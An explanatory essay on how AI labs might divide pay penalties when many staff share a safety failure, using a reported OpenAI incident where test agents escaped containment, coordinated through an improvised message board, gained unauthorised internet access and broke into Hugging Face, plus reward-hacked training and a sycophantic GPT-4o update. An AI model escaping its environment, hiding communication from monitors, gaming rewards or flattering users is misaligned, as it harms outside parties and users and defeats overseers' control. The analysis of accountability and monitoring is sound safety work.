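# Individual and collective pay penalties when many AI lab staff share responsibility for a safety failure

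## What are the three ways to penalise pay when many people share a failure?

A pay penalty is a cut to an employee's bonus, or other performance-based pay, because of a failure. Larger banks in the United Kingdom must be able to make such cuts, and their regulators have set out in some detail how they expect banks to decide on them. Those rules do not cover AI labs, but a lab that wanted to tie pay to safety would face the same difficulty as banks, because more than one person is usually responsible for a serious failure.

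Suppose a lab releases a frontier model, meaning one at or near the most capable level of its time, and the model causes serious harm outside the company. An internal review finds that four teams each missed something. The researchers who trained the model saw the harmful behaviour once and took it for noise. The safety evaluators tested a version that was a week out of date. The engineers who run the systems left open a permission they should have closed. The policy staff had written a release rule too vague for anyone to apply. Any of the four teams might have prevented the harm, but none caused it alone. The company's pay committee, the directors who approve bonuses and share awards, must now decide whether to cut everyone's pay, the pay of the executive in charge, or the pay of the particular people who made the mistakes.

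### In-year adjustment, malus and clawback

A company can take the money at different times, whoever loses it. Companies often defer part of a bonus, awarding it now and paying it in later years. The deferred part vests when it becomes the employee's own. An in-year adjustment cuts the bonus that the employee would otherwise have received for the current year. Malus reduces or cancels deferred pay that has not yet vested. Clawback recovers pay that has already vested or been paid out. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, groups all three under one heading in its *General guidance on the application of ex-post risk adjustment to variable remuneration* (2023). People often use "malus" and "clawback" interchangeably, as the Prudential Regulation Authority (the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' soundness) points out, but the terms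 apply to different money.

For example, a UK bank might award a trader a £200,000 bonus in early 2027 for work in 2026. For well-paid staff whose decisions can materially affect a bank's risks, UK rules require the bank to defer at least 40% of the first £660,000 of a bonus, and 60% of anything above that, for at least four years. The trader therefore gets £120,000 at once, and the other £80,000 vests in four yearly instalments of £20,000 from early 2028 to early 2031.

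In the middle of 2029 the bank discovers a failure from 2026 in which the trader played a part. Two instalments have vested by then, so the trader has received £160,000 and is still due £40,000. Using malus, the bank can withhold at most the £40,000. Using clawback, it can try to recover the £160,000, since a bonus of this kind stays open to clawback for at least seven years. With an in-year adjustment, it leaves the 2026 award unchanged and cuts the 2029 bonus, say from £180,000 to £90,000.

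In-year adjustment and malus are much easier to carry out than clawback, because the company still holds the money. With clawback, it has to recover cash from someone who may have spent it, paid tax on it or left the country. It therefore matters how quickly failures are discovered. Banks discovered 70% of the bad results of risk-taking within four years but fewer than half within three, according to an internal analysis reported in the Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS21/25* (2025), the policy statement that set the four-year minimum. Even within the four years, each instalment that vests reduces the sum that malus can cancel. If the trader's bank had made its discovery a year later, it could have cancelled only £20,000. A slow investigation has the same effect, so the UK regulators expect firms to freeze vesting for anyone under investigation.

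A company can use any of these instruments even if it has lost no money. The Prudential Regulation Authority counts a material failure of risk management as sufficient grounds on its own, and a lab could treat a near miss the same way.

### Who pays, what must be proved and who decides

A collective cut penalises the pay of a whole group without a finding about each member. It usually applies to the bonus pool, the total that a company sets aside for a year's bonuses before dividing it among staff. Everyone paid from the pool receives less, including people who had nothing to do with the failure and even those who warned about it. The pay committee has to establish that a failure happened, how serious it was and which part of the company was responsible, but it doesn't have to investigate individuals. In the example, the committee might take 10% off the whole lab's bonus pool, or 40% off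 only the four teams' shares. Most collective cuts are in-year adjustments, because a pool exists only until the company divides it, but a company could also cancel the same fraction of every group member's deferred pay.

A duty on senior managers concentrates the loss on a few people near the top. In UK financial regulation, a senior manager is someone the regulators have approved to hold a designated senior role with written responsibilities. Proving that a manager broke the duty means showing that the failure fell within those responsibilities and that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. Reasonable steps are those a competent person in the same role would have taken, knowing what the manager knew or should have known. The manager need not have made the technical mistake, or even heard of it at the time. Suppose a lab executive's written responsibilities include release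 decisions. If the executive had no means of checking that the evaluators were testing the final version of the model, a pay cut looks easy to justify. The case is much weaker if the executive had set up a sound check and somebody falsified its results. In UK banking, the regulators decide whether a manager has broken the legal duty, while the firm's own pay committee decides what happens to the bonus.

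A named-individual penalty falls on an identified person because of that person's own conduct or assigned responsibility. It requires the most proof, because the committee must establish what the person did or failed to do, what they knew, and how much that contributed to the harm. This takes an investigation in which the person has a chance to answer. The penalty can also fall on people who did not make the original mistake. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks to consider cutting the pay of staff who could reasonably have known of a failure and did not report or escalate it. Under that approach, a lab could consider penalising both the researcher who dismissed the odd result and a colleague who read the same log and did not report it. The heavier burden of proof allows the committee to impose a much heavier penalty. Where both personal responsibility and impact are high, the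 Financial Conduct Authority sets the starting point at up to 100%.

A cut to a senior manager's bonus and a penalty for fault both fall on one named person, but they differ in when the responsibility arises. A senior manager accepts responsibility for a known area when taking the job, and can spend money on checks or refuse to sign off a release before anything goes wrong. Responsibility for fault is assigned only after investigators have traced the harm back through the organisation. The researcher who dismissed the harmful behaviour as noise had no warning that this judgement would matter more than the many other small ones made that week.

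The difference in timing also affects who can avoid a penalty. If the investigators conclude that each team made one small, forgivable slip, a penalty that depends on personal fault may fall on nobody. The committee can still examine whether the executive in charge of releases took reasonable steps to catch such slips. An executive who took every reasonable step keeps the bonus, however bad the harm. A company can combine the designs, and the UK regulators expect banks to do so where the circumstances justify it.

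### Diffusion of responsibility and the problem of many hands

Two problems make shared failures hard to deal with. They are easy to confuse, but a penalty that helps with one may do little for the other.

Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency of each person to feel or act less responsible when others share the responsibility. The best-known cases are emergencies, where bystanders are less likely to help if they can see other bystanders, because they assume somebody else will help or already has. It also occurs in working groups, where people put less effort into a common task. At the lab, the researcher who sees an odd result knows that the evaluators will test the model next week, while the evaluators assume that the researchers would have mentioned anything strange. Each is less careful as a result, for a reason that seems sensible to them. Diffusion concerns how people behave before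 the harm, and psychologists can study it by changing the size of a group and watching who acts.

The problem of many hands is the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for an outcome that many people contributed to. After the harm, the pay committee may have every log and email and still be unable to say whose failure it was, because each contribution was small, harmless in itself, or reasonable given what the other teams appeared to be doing.

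The problem of many hands and diffusion of responsibility can each occur without the other. Suppose four conscientious teams each make a reasonable but false assumption about how another team's system works, and together these assumptions lead to the model doing damage. Nobody felt less responsible because of the others, but the committee still faces the problem of many hands. Now suppose a rota makes one engineer responsible for answering alarms overnight, while five colleagues receive copies of them. The engineer ignores an alarm, assuming that one of the five has picked it up. This is diffusion of responsibility, but it is easy to identify who was responsible.

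In an organisation, the difficulty of assigning blame and the tendency to stay quiet probably reinforce each other. Staff who expect investigators to get lost among dozens of contributors have less to fear from staying quiet, and so less reason to speak up. A pay penalty therefore has to be something a committee can apply fairly after a failure, and the prospect of it has to make people more careful beforehand. A collective cut avoids the problem of many hands because the committee never has to divide the blame, but someone who shares the loss with five thousand colleagues may still assume that one of them will act. Penalties for named individuals give people a personal reason to take care, but also a reason to hide mistakes, and they work only if the committee can find the right person, which is difficult when many people contributed. With a senior manager's duty, the company settles part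 of the question in advance by writing down who answers for what, although the researcher and the evaluator may feel no more responsible than before. So far these are only expectations about behaviour, and some may turn out to be wrong.

### How frontier labs pay their staff

The bank rules are designed for people who earn a large part of their pay in bonuses. Frontier AI labs pay a salary, a bonus for some staff, and equity, a stake in the company that vests over several years. OpenAI has advertised a research scientist post at $250,000 to $445,000 a year plus equity, with performance-related bonuses for "eligible employees". Anthropic advertised a research post at $315,000 to $340,000 with equity and a package that "may include incentive compensation". For a more senior technical role at $500,000 to $850,000, it listed only equity and benefits on top of salary, and mentioned bonuses only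 for sales jobs. Some of the people whose work bears most directly on safety may therefore have no annual bonus to cut. Labs also pay bonuses outside any yearly cycle. CTech, an Israeli technology news site, cites a report that OpenAI gave its research and engineering staff one-time bonuses, some worth several million dollars.

Equity is far larger than the advertised salaries. Fore (2026, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*) reports an average of $1.5 million in stock for each of OpenAI's roughly 4,000 workers. Kabir (2026, *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*) uses Anthropic's updated prospectus to calculate a cost of $106,920 per employee per month in the third quarter of 2026. That annual rate of about $1.3 million suggests that much of the bill is not salary.

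At these pay levels, a penalty on bonuses has limited effect. Take an OpenAI employee with a salary of $350,000 and the average $1.5 million in stock, and assume a bonus of a fifth of salary, or $70,000. Cancelling the whole bonus would take away less than 4% of the employee's pay for the year. A 20% cut to the bonus pool, severe by most standards for a collective penalty, would cost the same person $14,000, or about 0.7%.

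The bonus is even smaller compared with the shares that staff already hold. Anthropic priced its shares at $83 each for its stock-market listing in November 2026. At that price, its 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion, or about $44 million each, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth*. At least 400 early hires hold $100 million or more, and if the total includes the seven cofounders, who hold about $19.9 billion each, the average for everyone else is closer to $18 million. Staff with holdings this large already face a kind of collective loss after a safety failure, without a committee having to impose it. If the failure took 1% off the share price, someone with $18 million in stock would lose $180,000.

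A lab that wanted a penalty to have a real effect would therefore have to look at equity. Unvested equity resembles a banker's deferred bonus in that the employee has to wait for it, but the conditions may be quite different. Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, describes the stock units of Dario and Daniela Amodei, the company's chief executive and president, which vest every quarter over several years as long as they remain at the company. For malus, a company needs a further term in the award that lets it cancel unvested stock because of a safety failure. That term is far easier to include at the start than to add once the employee holds the award.

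The amount of pay that malus could reach also depends on how fast equity vests, and competition for staff has pushed labs to vest it faster. OpenAI has shortened the vesting schedule for new employees' stock options to fend off rival recruiters, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. At Anthropic, Fore reports, staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading, and can sell another 35% after the company publishes its 2026 earnings. Once an employee has sold vested shares, the company can only use clawback, which means trying to recover the cash from the employee.

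## How does one safety failure at an AI lab come to involve many teams?

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has published an account of a real failure that involved at least as many teams as the four in the imaginary lab. In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI models left their intended environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Staff had seen an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks on its own) breaking the rules in late May, almost eight weeks before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible for the break-in.

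The tests were part of ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Most of the harmful activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI ran the tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have because it wanted to learn what the models could do at full strength before choosing protections for a release. That reason was sensible, but it made safety depend heavily on the isolation of the test environment and on the people watching it.

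### Decisions from late May to late July

Most of the dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board where agents were leaving notes for one another, and also saw unauthorised internet access. OpenAI does not name the team or say whom it told. *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a warning that the company ignored. OpenAI's wording supports a narrower claim, since the team may have dismissed what it saw, reported it to someone who did, or never realised that reporting it was its job. A pay committee would treat those three cases very differently.

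A month later, on 27 June, a security monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the run was using an internal software service as a message board. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run. People had most of the relevant facts by this point, but they let the run continue. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice. It also doesn't say who received it, so it is unclear whether the on-call staff made the decision or only advised whoever did.

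Late on 4 July, heavy activity by the agents knocked the service offline. While restoring it the next day, responders found evidence that an intruder had gained administrator-level control, and they opened a security incident. They took the service down, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weakness they had found and brought up a rebuilt version on 6 July. They also reported the weakness to the software's developer. The evaluations resumed on 7 July.

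The repair of the compromised server was quick and looks competent. But the leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board, which responders had identified eight days earlier, and did not grasp the significance of the agents' communication. The information was already inside the department that deals with incidents, and it seems to have been lost on the way up to the people in charge there, rather than between departments.

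Agents had internet access again within a day of the restart. The intrusion into Hugging Face happened between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert inside OpenAI's own network set off an investigation. Staff connected the two events on 20 July and told Hugging Face, and OpenAI publicly disclosed its involvement on 21 July. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that this was about a week after the intrusion.

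Even then, stopping everything took time. OpenAI reported that all work with that family of models had been shut down by 23 July, and it ended training and use of the main model on 25 July. On 29 July it found one more version still running. Nguyen and colleagues count 64 days from the first observation to the shutdown of that version.

### The monitors and the authority to stop

OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags signs of misbehaviour. It used this software on many of its large training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on the evaluations in this incident. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

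That estimate probably overstates how well the monitors would have worked. OpenAI improved them during the investigation, when it knew what kinds of behaviour to look for, so the versions available in July might have done worse. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it. The alert on 27 June reached the right people within a day, but the run continued.

The changes since then deal with both problems. OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or in evaluations. For the most severe alerts, the system pages staff at any hour. They can end the experiment, and they are expected to pause it unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. By contrast, the June run continued because nobody had concluded that it must stop.

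OpenAI is also writing down which teams must respond to misbehaving models, who can pause or end the activity, who decides whether to tell affected outsiders, and who approves a restart. It describes this as clarifying "decision rights", which suggests those rights were unclear in June and July, although the company does not say so outright. When it published its report in August, it was still reviewing how its working practices had affected its earlier responses.

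### Which function missed what

OpenAI has not published a chart showing which teams did what in the incident, so the table sorts the lapses by type of work. One team may have done more than one type.

| Function | Lapse | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Training research | Cheating and unauthorised communication grew more common during training, and researchers measured the rise only afterwards | Whether anyone noticed the trend at the time |
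| Evaluation | Staff ran high-risk tests without the monitors that OpenAI used elsewhere | Whether anyone chose to leave the monitors off, or nobody thought of it |
| Infrastructure and security | The test environment failed to contain the models, on-call staff saw no need to stop the run, and the July repair left new ways out | The reasons for the June advice |
| Policy | Staff lacked clear rules on when to escalate a concern and who could stop a run | Who was responsible for writing such rules |
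| Leadership | Leaders handling the July incident missed the significance of the earlier signs, and the evaluations resumed | Who approved the restart, and what that person knew |

The training lapse is the hardest to judge. OpenAI searched its records and found cases in which training had rewarded cheating. In one, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original found a way to copy it and earned a high reward. But OpenAI also notes that developers often want agents to find clever shortcuts, which makes it hard to tell those shortcuts from cheating during training.

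The evaluators' choice of tasks also looks worse in hindsight. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, some of which may have no solution. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. Agents that could not solve a task rarely gave up, and some with very large reasoning budgets turned to riskier methods. But a good test of a frontier model needs some tasks that current models can't do, or it can't measure improvement. Including hard tasks, allowing long reasoning and removing safeguards each had a purpose, and the danger came largely from doing all three in an environment that leaked.

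Besides the missing rules for incidents, there is disagreement about when existing rules apply. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, requires safeguards against misalignment (roughly, a model acting against its developer's intentions) once a model is dangerous enough. In February 2026, safety experts said the company had failed to apply them to GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model to reach its "high" level of cybersecurity risk. OpenAI answered that the rule applied only if such a model could also work independently for long periods. Fortune (2026) observed that the models in the July incident reportedly did so for days, which would seem to satisfy even that narrower reading. When a company and outside experts disagree about when a safeguard is compulsory, the staff setting up a test are unlikely to be sure either.

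Months before the incident, two employees emailed senior executives to warn that nobody was properly monitoring new models during testing, according to The New York Times, whose reporters saw the messages (*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*, 2026). The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on the problems people report. The two employees spoke up and people above them decided not to act, which differs from the silence one would expect from diffusion of responsibility.

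People disagree about how far up the company the blame should go. OpenAI stresses that the agents combined several previously unknown software flaws, and calls the incident "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Nguyen and colleagues think this kind of account helps the company, because it turns attention to the model's behaviour and away from the managers who set the goals and limits. They want investigators to start with management's decisions. OpenAI is probably right that nobody could have predicted the exact route, but staff did not need to predict it to stop the run. They saw signs of trouble in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, all before the intrusion began. The dates alone do not show what share of the failure belongs to each function.

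### What OpenAI has not made public

The published account describes what the models did almost hour by hour but gives much less detail about the people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the account contains essentially no reasoning by OpenAI employees. It includes advice that on-call staff gave, but not what they believed about the run, how busy they were or whether they felt able to recommend halting someone else's experiment.

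An outside review might have filled the gap. OpenAI commissioned one from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, but asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period begins on the day the evaluations resumed and ends six days before the alert that exposed the incident. It leaves out the late-May observation, the advice of 27 June and the response of 5 July, which are the human decisions that a pay committee would most want to understand. The two groups studied the models' behaviour, and METR acknowledged that it had not assessed how well OpenAI's safeguards or investigation worked.

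When something goes wrong at an AI lab, the company itself currently chooses which details to publish, as Nolan (2026) points out in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*. That may change in this case because a United States Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries.

OpenAI has not said whether the incident affected anyone's bonus or equity. As of early December 2026, no news outlet appears to have reported a pay cut or other discipline for the lapses themselves.

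OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff around the start of October. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the incident, and one of those two was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the company accused the three of mishandling sensitive information and did not link the dismissals to the incident or to their dealings with METR. Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, reports that the three say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety, which the company disputes. Neither side presents the dismissals as a penalty for what went wrong between May and July. The three wrote in a joint letter that talk about the firings had left colleagues "afraid to speak" up. That could affect how the company handles its next failure,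 because an investigation of a shared failure relies on people being willing to describe their own part in it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had an earlier and milder failure, with no security breach, in April 2025. On 24 April it began releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, markedly more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI started withdrawing the update on 28 April and explained the failure a few days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

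The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery. If that is right, no single change caused the failure, and a committee looking for one person to blame would have found several people whose own work had passed its tests.

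The combined update then went through review. The automated test results were generally good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. The safety tests that could block a release mainly checked for direct harm by malicious users, which does not include flattery. None of the tests before release measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time and OpenAI was researching related subjects such as emotional reliance.

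People came closer to catching the sycophancy than the tests did. The expert testers, who talk with each new model before launch, didn't explicitly name it, but some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and others were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

Someone then had to decide whether to act on the favourable numbers or the uneasy impression. In its review, OpenAI writes "we decided to launch" without naming a person or role. The company calls this the wrong call, and has since promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch and to let such concerns block a release even when the numbers look good.

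### What the two failures have in common

In both cases, people at the company had the knowledge needed to prevent the failure, but it was split among them. In April 2025, researchers were studying emotional reliance, testers had a feeling they could not quite describe, and whoever approved the launch had good results. In 2026, one team had seen the message board in May, responders saw it again in June, and the leaders of the July response were looking at a broken server. Someone with all the information would have had a strong case for stopping. Each piece of information was easier to dismiss on its own, so several people may have acted reasonably on what they knew even though the company as a whole did not.

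It was also unclear who had the authority to stop the work, and it continued by default. The GPT-4o testers could give their impressions, but OpenAI had no firm rule that concerns about the model's manner should delay a launch. The on-call staff in June 2026 could advise, but it is unclear whether they could have halted the run over the evaluators' objections. Once the GPT-4o update was public and the problem was obvious, OpenAI began to withdraw it within a day, so it evidently had people who could stop a model. But before the harm was visible, nobody was clearly responsible for deciding how much doubt justified stopping.

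The third resemblance is more of an inference, because OpenAI does not report what its teams assumed about one another. Each gap makes sense if the people nearest to it believed that another check covered it, which would be diffusion of responsibility. Turning off safeguards for a test is reasonable if the environment is secure. Leaving the monitors off is reasonable if security staff will notice trouble, and restarting after a repair is reasonable if somebody has established why the service failed. In the GPT-4o case, a reviewer could have taken a good result from the user trial as evidence that the model's manner was fine, though the trial recorded only whether people liked it. The same gaps could also have come from deadlines, unclear job descriptions or honest mistakes about how another team's system worked. An investigator would need the messages and recollections of the people involved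 to tell these explanations apart, and OpenAI has not published them.

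## How can responsibility for a shared failure be divided?

Even a pay committee with every message and recollection would need a principle for dividing responsibility among the people involved. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) looked for such a principle for government, where many officials contribute to most decisions, and named the difficulty "the problem of many hands". Thompson argued that the two usual answers, blaming the person in charge and blaming the whole organisation, both distort the idea of responsibility.

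### Blaming the leader or the whole organisation

Hierarchical blame falls on the person highest in the chain of command. That person cannot control everything subordinates do, so the blame may be undeserved. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, observes that political leaders who publicly "take responsibility" typically suffer few consequences, and that their statements often cut short the search for others who were responsible.

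Collective blame makes every member of the organisation equally blameworthy, or else excuses them all. At OpenAI, it would treat the two employees who warned about monitoring the same as the executives who rejected the warning. Penalising the organisation instead of its staff doesn't avoid this problem, because the staff still bear many of the consequences. Thompson accepts that organisations should sometimes pay, and objects only when individuals are not also held responsible.

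Thompson prefers personal responsibility, under which people are responsible for an outcome if their acts or omissions helped cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. This covers more people than one might expect if investigators describe the outcome narrowly. It is hard to say who caused "the break-in at Hugging Face", but only a few people can have caused "the test run continued after the June alert". Ignorance is also a limited excuse. An executive who rewards staff for finishing quickly can be responsible without foreseeing which engineer will skip which check, because somebody was always likely to skip one.

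Dividing responsibility is also useful in practice. Thompson argues that incentives work less well when they are aimed at conduct that people cannot reasonably see as their own responsibility. If a lab cut the bonus pool shared by all its staff, most of those who lost money would be penalized for conduct of this kind.

Investigators need to know who did what even if the company penalises nobody. The 9/11 Commission chose not to blame individuals, and Thompson thinks this weakened its proposals. Its report used phrases such as "information was not shared" without identifying who had failed to share it, so readers could not tell which jobs needed to change.

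The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to software in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) restates her account and extends it to machine learning. On this account, a person is to blame for a harm if they caused it through a faulty action, and four things make such people hard to find in computing. Many people work on the same system, which makes it hard to tell who caused the harm. Developers treat bugs as inevitable, which makes it hard to tell whether anyone was at fault. People blame the computer as if it could be held responsible, and software companies disclaim liability for products they own.

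Cooper and colleagues add that a person's position, such as corporate officer, can make them answerable for a harm they did not directly cause. Causing a harm, being at fault for it and having to answer for it are therefore separate matters, and a pay committee has to decide which of them it is penalising.

### When the "but for" test fails

Under the standard "but for" test of causation, a person caused a harm if it would not have happened but for what they did or failed to do. The test works for the imaginary lab with four teams, since any of them might have prevented the harm. It fails when two faults would each have been enough to cause the harm. Suppose one engineer leaves a network port open, another leaves an administrator password in a file that the agents can read, and either mistake would have let the agents out. By the "but for" test, neither engineer caused the escape, because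 without either one's mistake the agents would still have got out through the other's.

Stewart, in *Overdetermined Atrocities*, describes the same difficulty with a firing squad of eight soldiers, each of whom can say that the prisoner would have died anyway. In organisations, the excuse is usually "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have", which is often true because one employee can easily replace another. But Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, points out that if the excuse clears one person, it must clear all the others too, which leaves nobody responsible.

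A common repair is the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test, which *Voids or Fragmentation* (Braham and van Hees, 2018) uses. A fault counts as a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that were together enough to produce the harm, and that would not have been enough without it. The open port and the exposed password both pass. However, the test gives only a yes or a no, so it treats someone who joined ten others in approving a release unanimously the same as someone whose vote decided the matter by six to five.

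### Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility

*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) proposes a measure that can distinguish those two voters. It uses a causal model made up of variables, such as whether each person carried out a check, and equations that give the outcome for any combination of their values. The analyst imagines changing other people's choices until a given person becomes pivotal, meaning that a different choice by that person would have changed the outcome. If *k* is the smallest number of changes needed, the person's degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + *k*). Someone who was already pivotal scores 1, and someone whose act was not a cause scores 0.

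If four successive checks all lapsed, and any one of them would have stopped the failure, then each of the four people responsible for the checks was pivotal as things stood, so *k* is 0 and each scores 1.

In the port and password example, the first engineer would be pivotal only if the second engineer had not made a mistake. That is one change, so *k* is 1 and the score is 1/2. The second engineer scores 1/2 for the same reason.

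Suppose eleven people vote unanimously to approve a release that needs a majority. One person's vote becomes decisive only after five others switch sides, making the count six to five. So *k* is 5, and each of the eleven scores 1/6. If the vote had been six to five, each of the six in favour would have scored 1 and the five against would have scored 0.

The results match a common intuition that a deciding vote carries more responsibility than one vote among many. Chockler (2016) reports in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that the measure also qualitatively matches how people allocate responsibility.

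### Shares that add up to one

The scores measure how close each person came to being decisive, so they need not add up to 1. Four people who each score 1 have a total of 4, and the eleven voters have a total of 11/6.

The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort, can also divide responsibility into shares. To calculate them, we suppose that everyone starts by acting properly and that people then commit their faults one at a time in a random order. A person's share is the fraction of all possible orders in which that person's fault changes the outcome from safe to harmful. The shares always sum to one because exactly one fault changes the outcome in each order.

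In symbols, let *v*(*S*) be 1 if the faults of a group *S* would have caused the harm by themselves, and 0 otherwise. With *n* people involved, person *i*'s share is the sum, over every group *S* that leaves *i* out, of

|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)].

With four lapsed checks, the harm occurs only after the last lapse. Each person comes last in a quarter of the orders, so each share is 1/4. With two faults that were each sufficient, whoever comes first causes the harm, so each share is 1/2. In the vote, the sixth approval decides the outcome, and each person is sixth in one eleventh of the orders, so each share is 1/11.

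| Failure | Chockler–Halpern score, each person | Total of scores | Shapley share, each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four checks lapse, any one would have stopped it | 1 | 4 | 1/4 |
| Two faults, each enough alone | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Eleven approve under majority rule | 1/6 | 11/6 | 1/11 |

Suppose the committee decides that a failure should cost the people involved £120,000 in total. If it multiplied that sum by each person's Chockler–Halpern score, it would take a total of £480,000 from the four people with lapsed checks, or £220,000 from the eleven voters. If it used Shapley shares instead, it would take £30,000 from each of the four, or about £10,900 from each voter, and the total would be £120,000 in either case.

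Dividing each score by the total of the scores also gives the right sum, and in these three examples it matches the Shapley value because everyone's position is identical. The two methods give different answers when positions differ. Suppose an engineer's mistake was enough to cause the harm by itself, a researcher's and an evaluator's mistakes would have caused it only together, and all three occurred. Each person needs one change to become pivotal, so each scores 1/2, and dividing by the total assigns each a third. The Shapley shares are 2/3 for the engineer and 1/6 for each of the others, which seems closer to what most people would think fair.

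*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) also criticizes the earlier measure, degree of responsibility, for considering only the smallest group through which a person could make a difference and ignoring how many such groups the person belongs to. The paper proposes a Shapley-based value instead, but notes that degrees of responsibility can be compared across different failures, whereas a Shapley share only ranks people against others involved in the same failure. A committee that wanted to treat this year's failure consistently with last year's would need the earlier measure.

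The two methods also respond differently when more people are involved. If the lab adds a fifth check and it lapses too, each person's Shapley share falls from 1/4 to 1/5, even though each could still have stopped the harm alone. Each person's Chockler–Halpern score stays at 1. Shapley shares would therefore give someone worried about a penalty a reason to have as many colleagues as possible sign off. Both methods assign each person little responsibility in a large vote. If 1,001 people approve unanimously, each person's Chockler–Halpern score is 1/501.

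### The choice of causal model

The committee has to agree on a causal model before it can calculate responsibility, and the choice of model can change the result. In Chockler and Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks accurately at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. A model that records only who threw gives each of them a responsibility score of 1/2. A fuller model that also records whose rock hit the bottle gives Billy 0. Suzy then scores 1 if the analyst may imagine Billy's accurate throw missing, and 1/2 if not.

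Much the same is true of the engineers. If the logs show that the agents escaped through the open port, the causal score of the engineer who exposed the password drops from 1/2 to 0, although exposing the password was just as dangerous as leaving the port open. A committee may still want to penalise that mistake, as it might a near miss. The penalty would then be for the risk the engineer created, and the causal score would not help to set it.

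### Blame and what a person knew

In Chockler and Halpern's definitions, responsibility depends on what actually happened, while blame depends on what the person believed before acting. To calculate blame, the analyst lists the situations the person thought possible, works out the person's degree of responsibility in each, and averages these, weighting each situation by how likely the person thought it was.

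They illustrate this with a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has a live bullet. None of them knows who has it. After they fire, the marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the other nine have 0. If each thought he had a one-in-ten chance of having the live bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

This definition can assign uncomfortably little blame to each of the four people running the checks, even when any one of them could have prevented the harm. Suppose the evaluator skips a test, believing there is only a 10% chance that the other three checks will all fail. In the other 90% of cases, no harm occurs and the omission causes nothing. The evaluator's blame is therefore 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, even if the other checks do all fail and the evaluator's responsibility is 1. If all four people reason this way, their blame adds up to only 0.4.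 Each person's blame is low because they trusted the others to prevent the harm, and the same trust underlies diffusion of responsibility.

The remedy is to base blame on what the person should have believed. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. Judged by the doctor's own beliefs, the blame for the patient's death is zero. But if the danger is well documented, a lawyer can argue that the doctor should have known about it and checked the patient's blood pressure, which would make the blame high. Similarly, if the evaluator had access to logs that would have led them to estimate a 60% chance of the other checks failing, the evaluator's blame rises to 0.6. Few committees could defend a specific number for such a probability, but a committee could ask which records the person had good reason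 to read.

Even this adjusted figure does not measure culpability, meaning how much a person deserves a penalty. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out the person's intentions and alternatives, though they think moral judgements seem to need both. One engineer may have left the port open after misreading an ambiguous instruction, while the other exposed the password to get round a security review. Each scores 1/2 for the escape, but few people would cut their pay equally.

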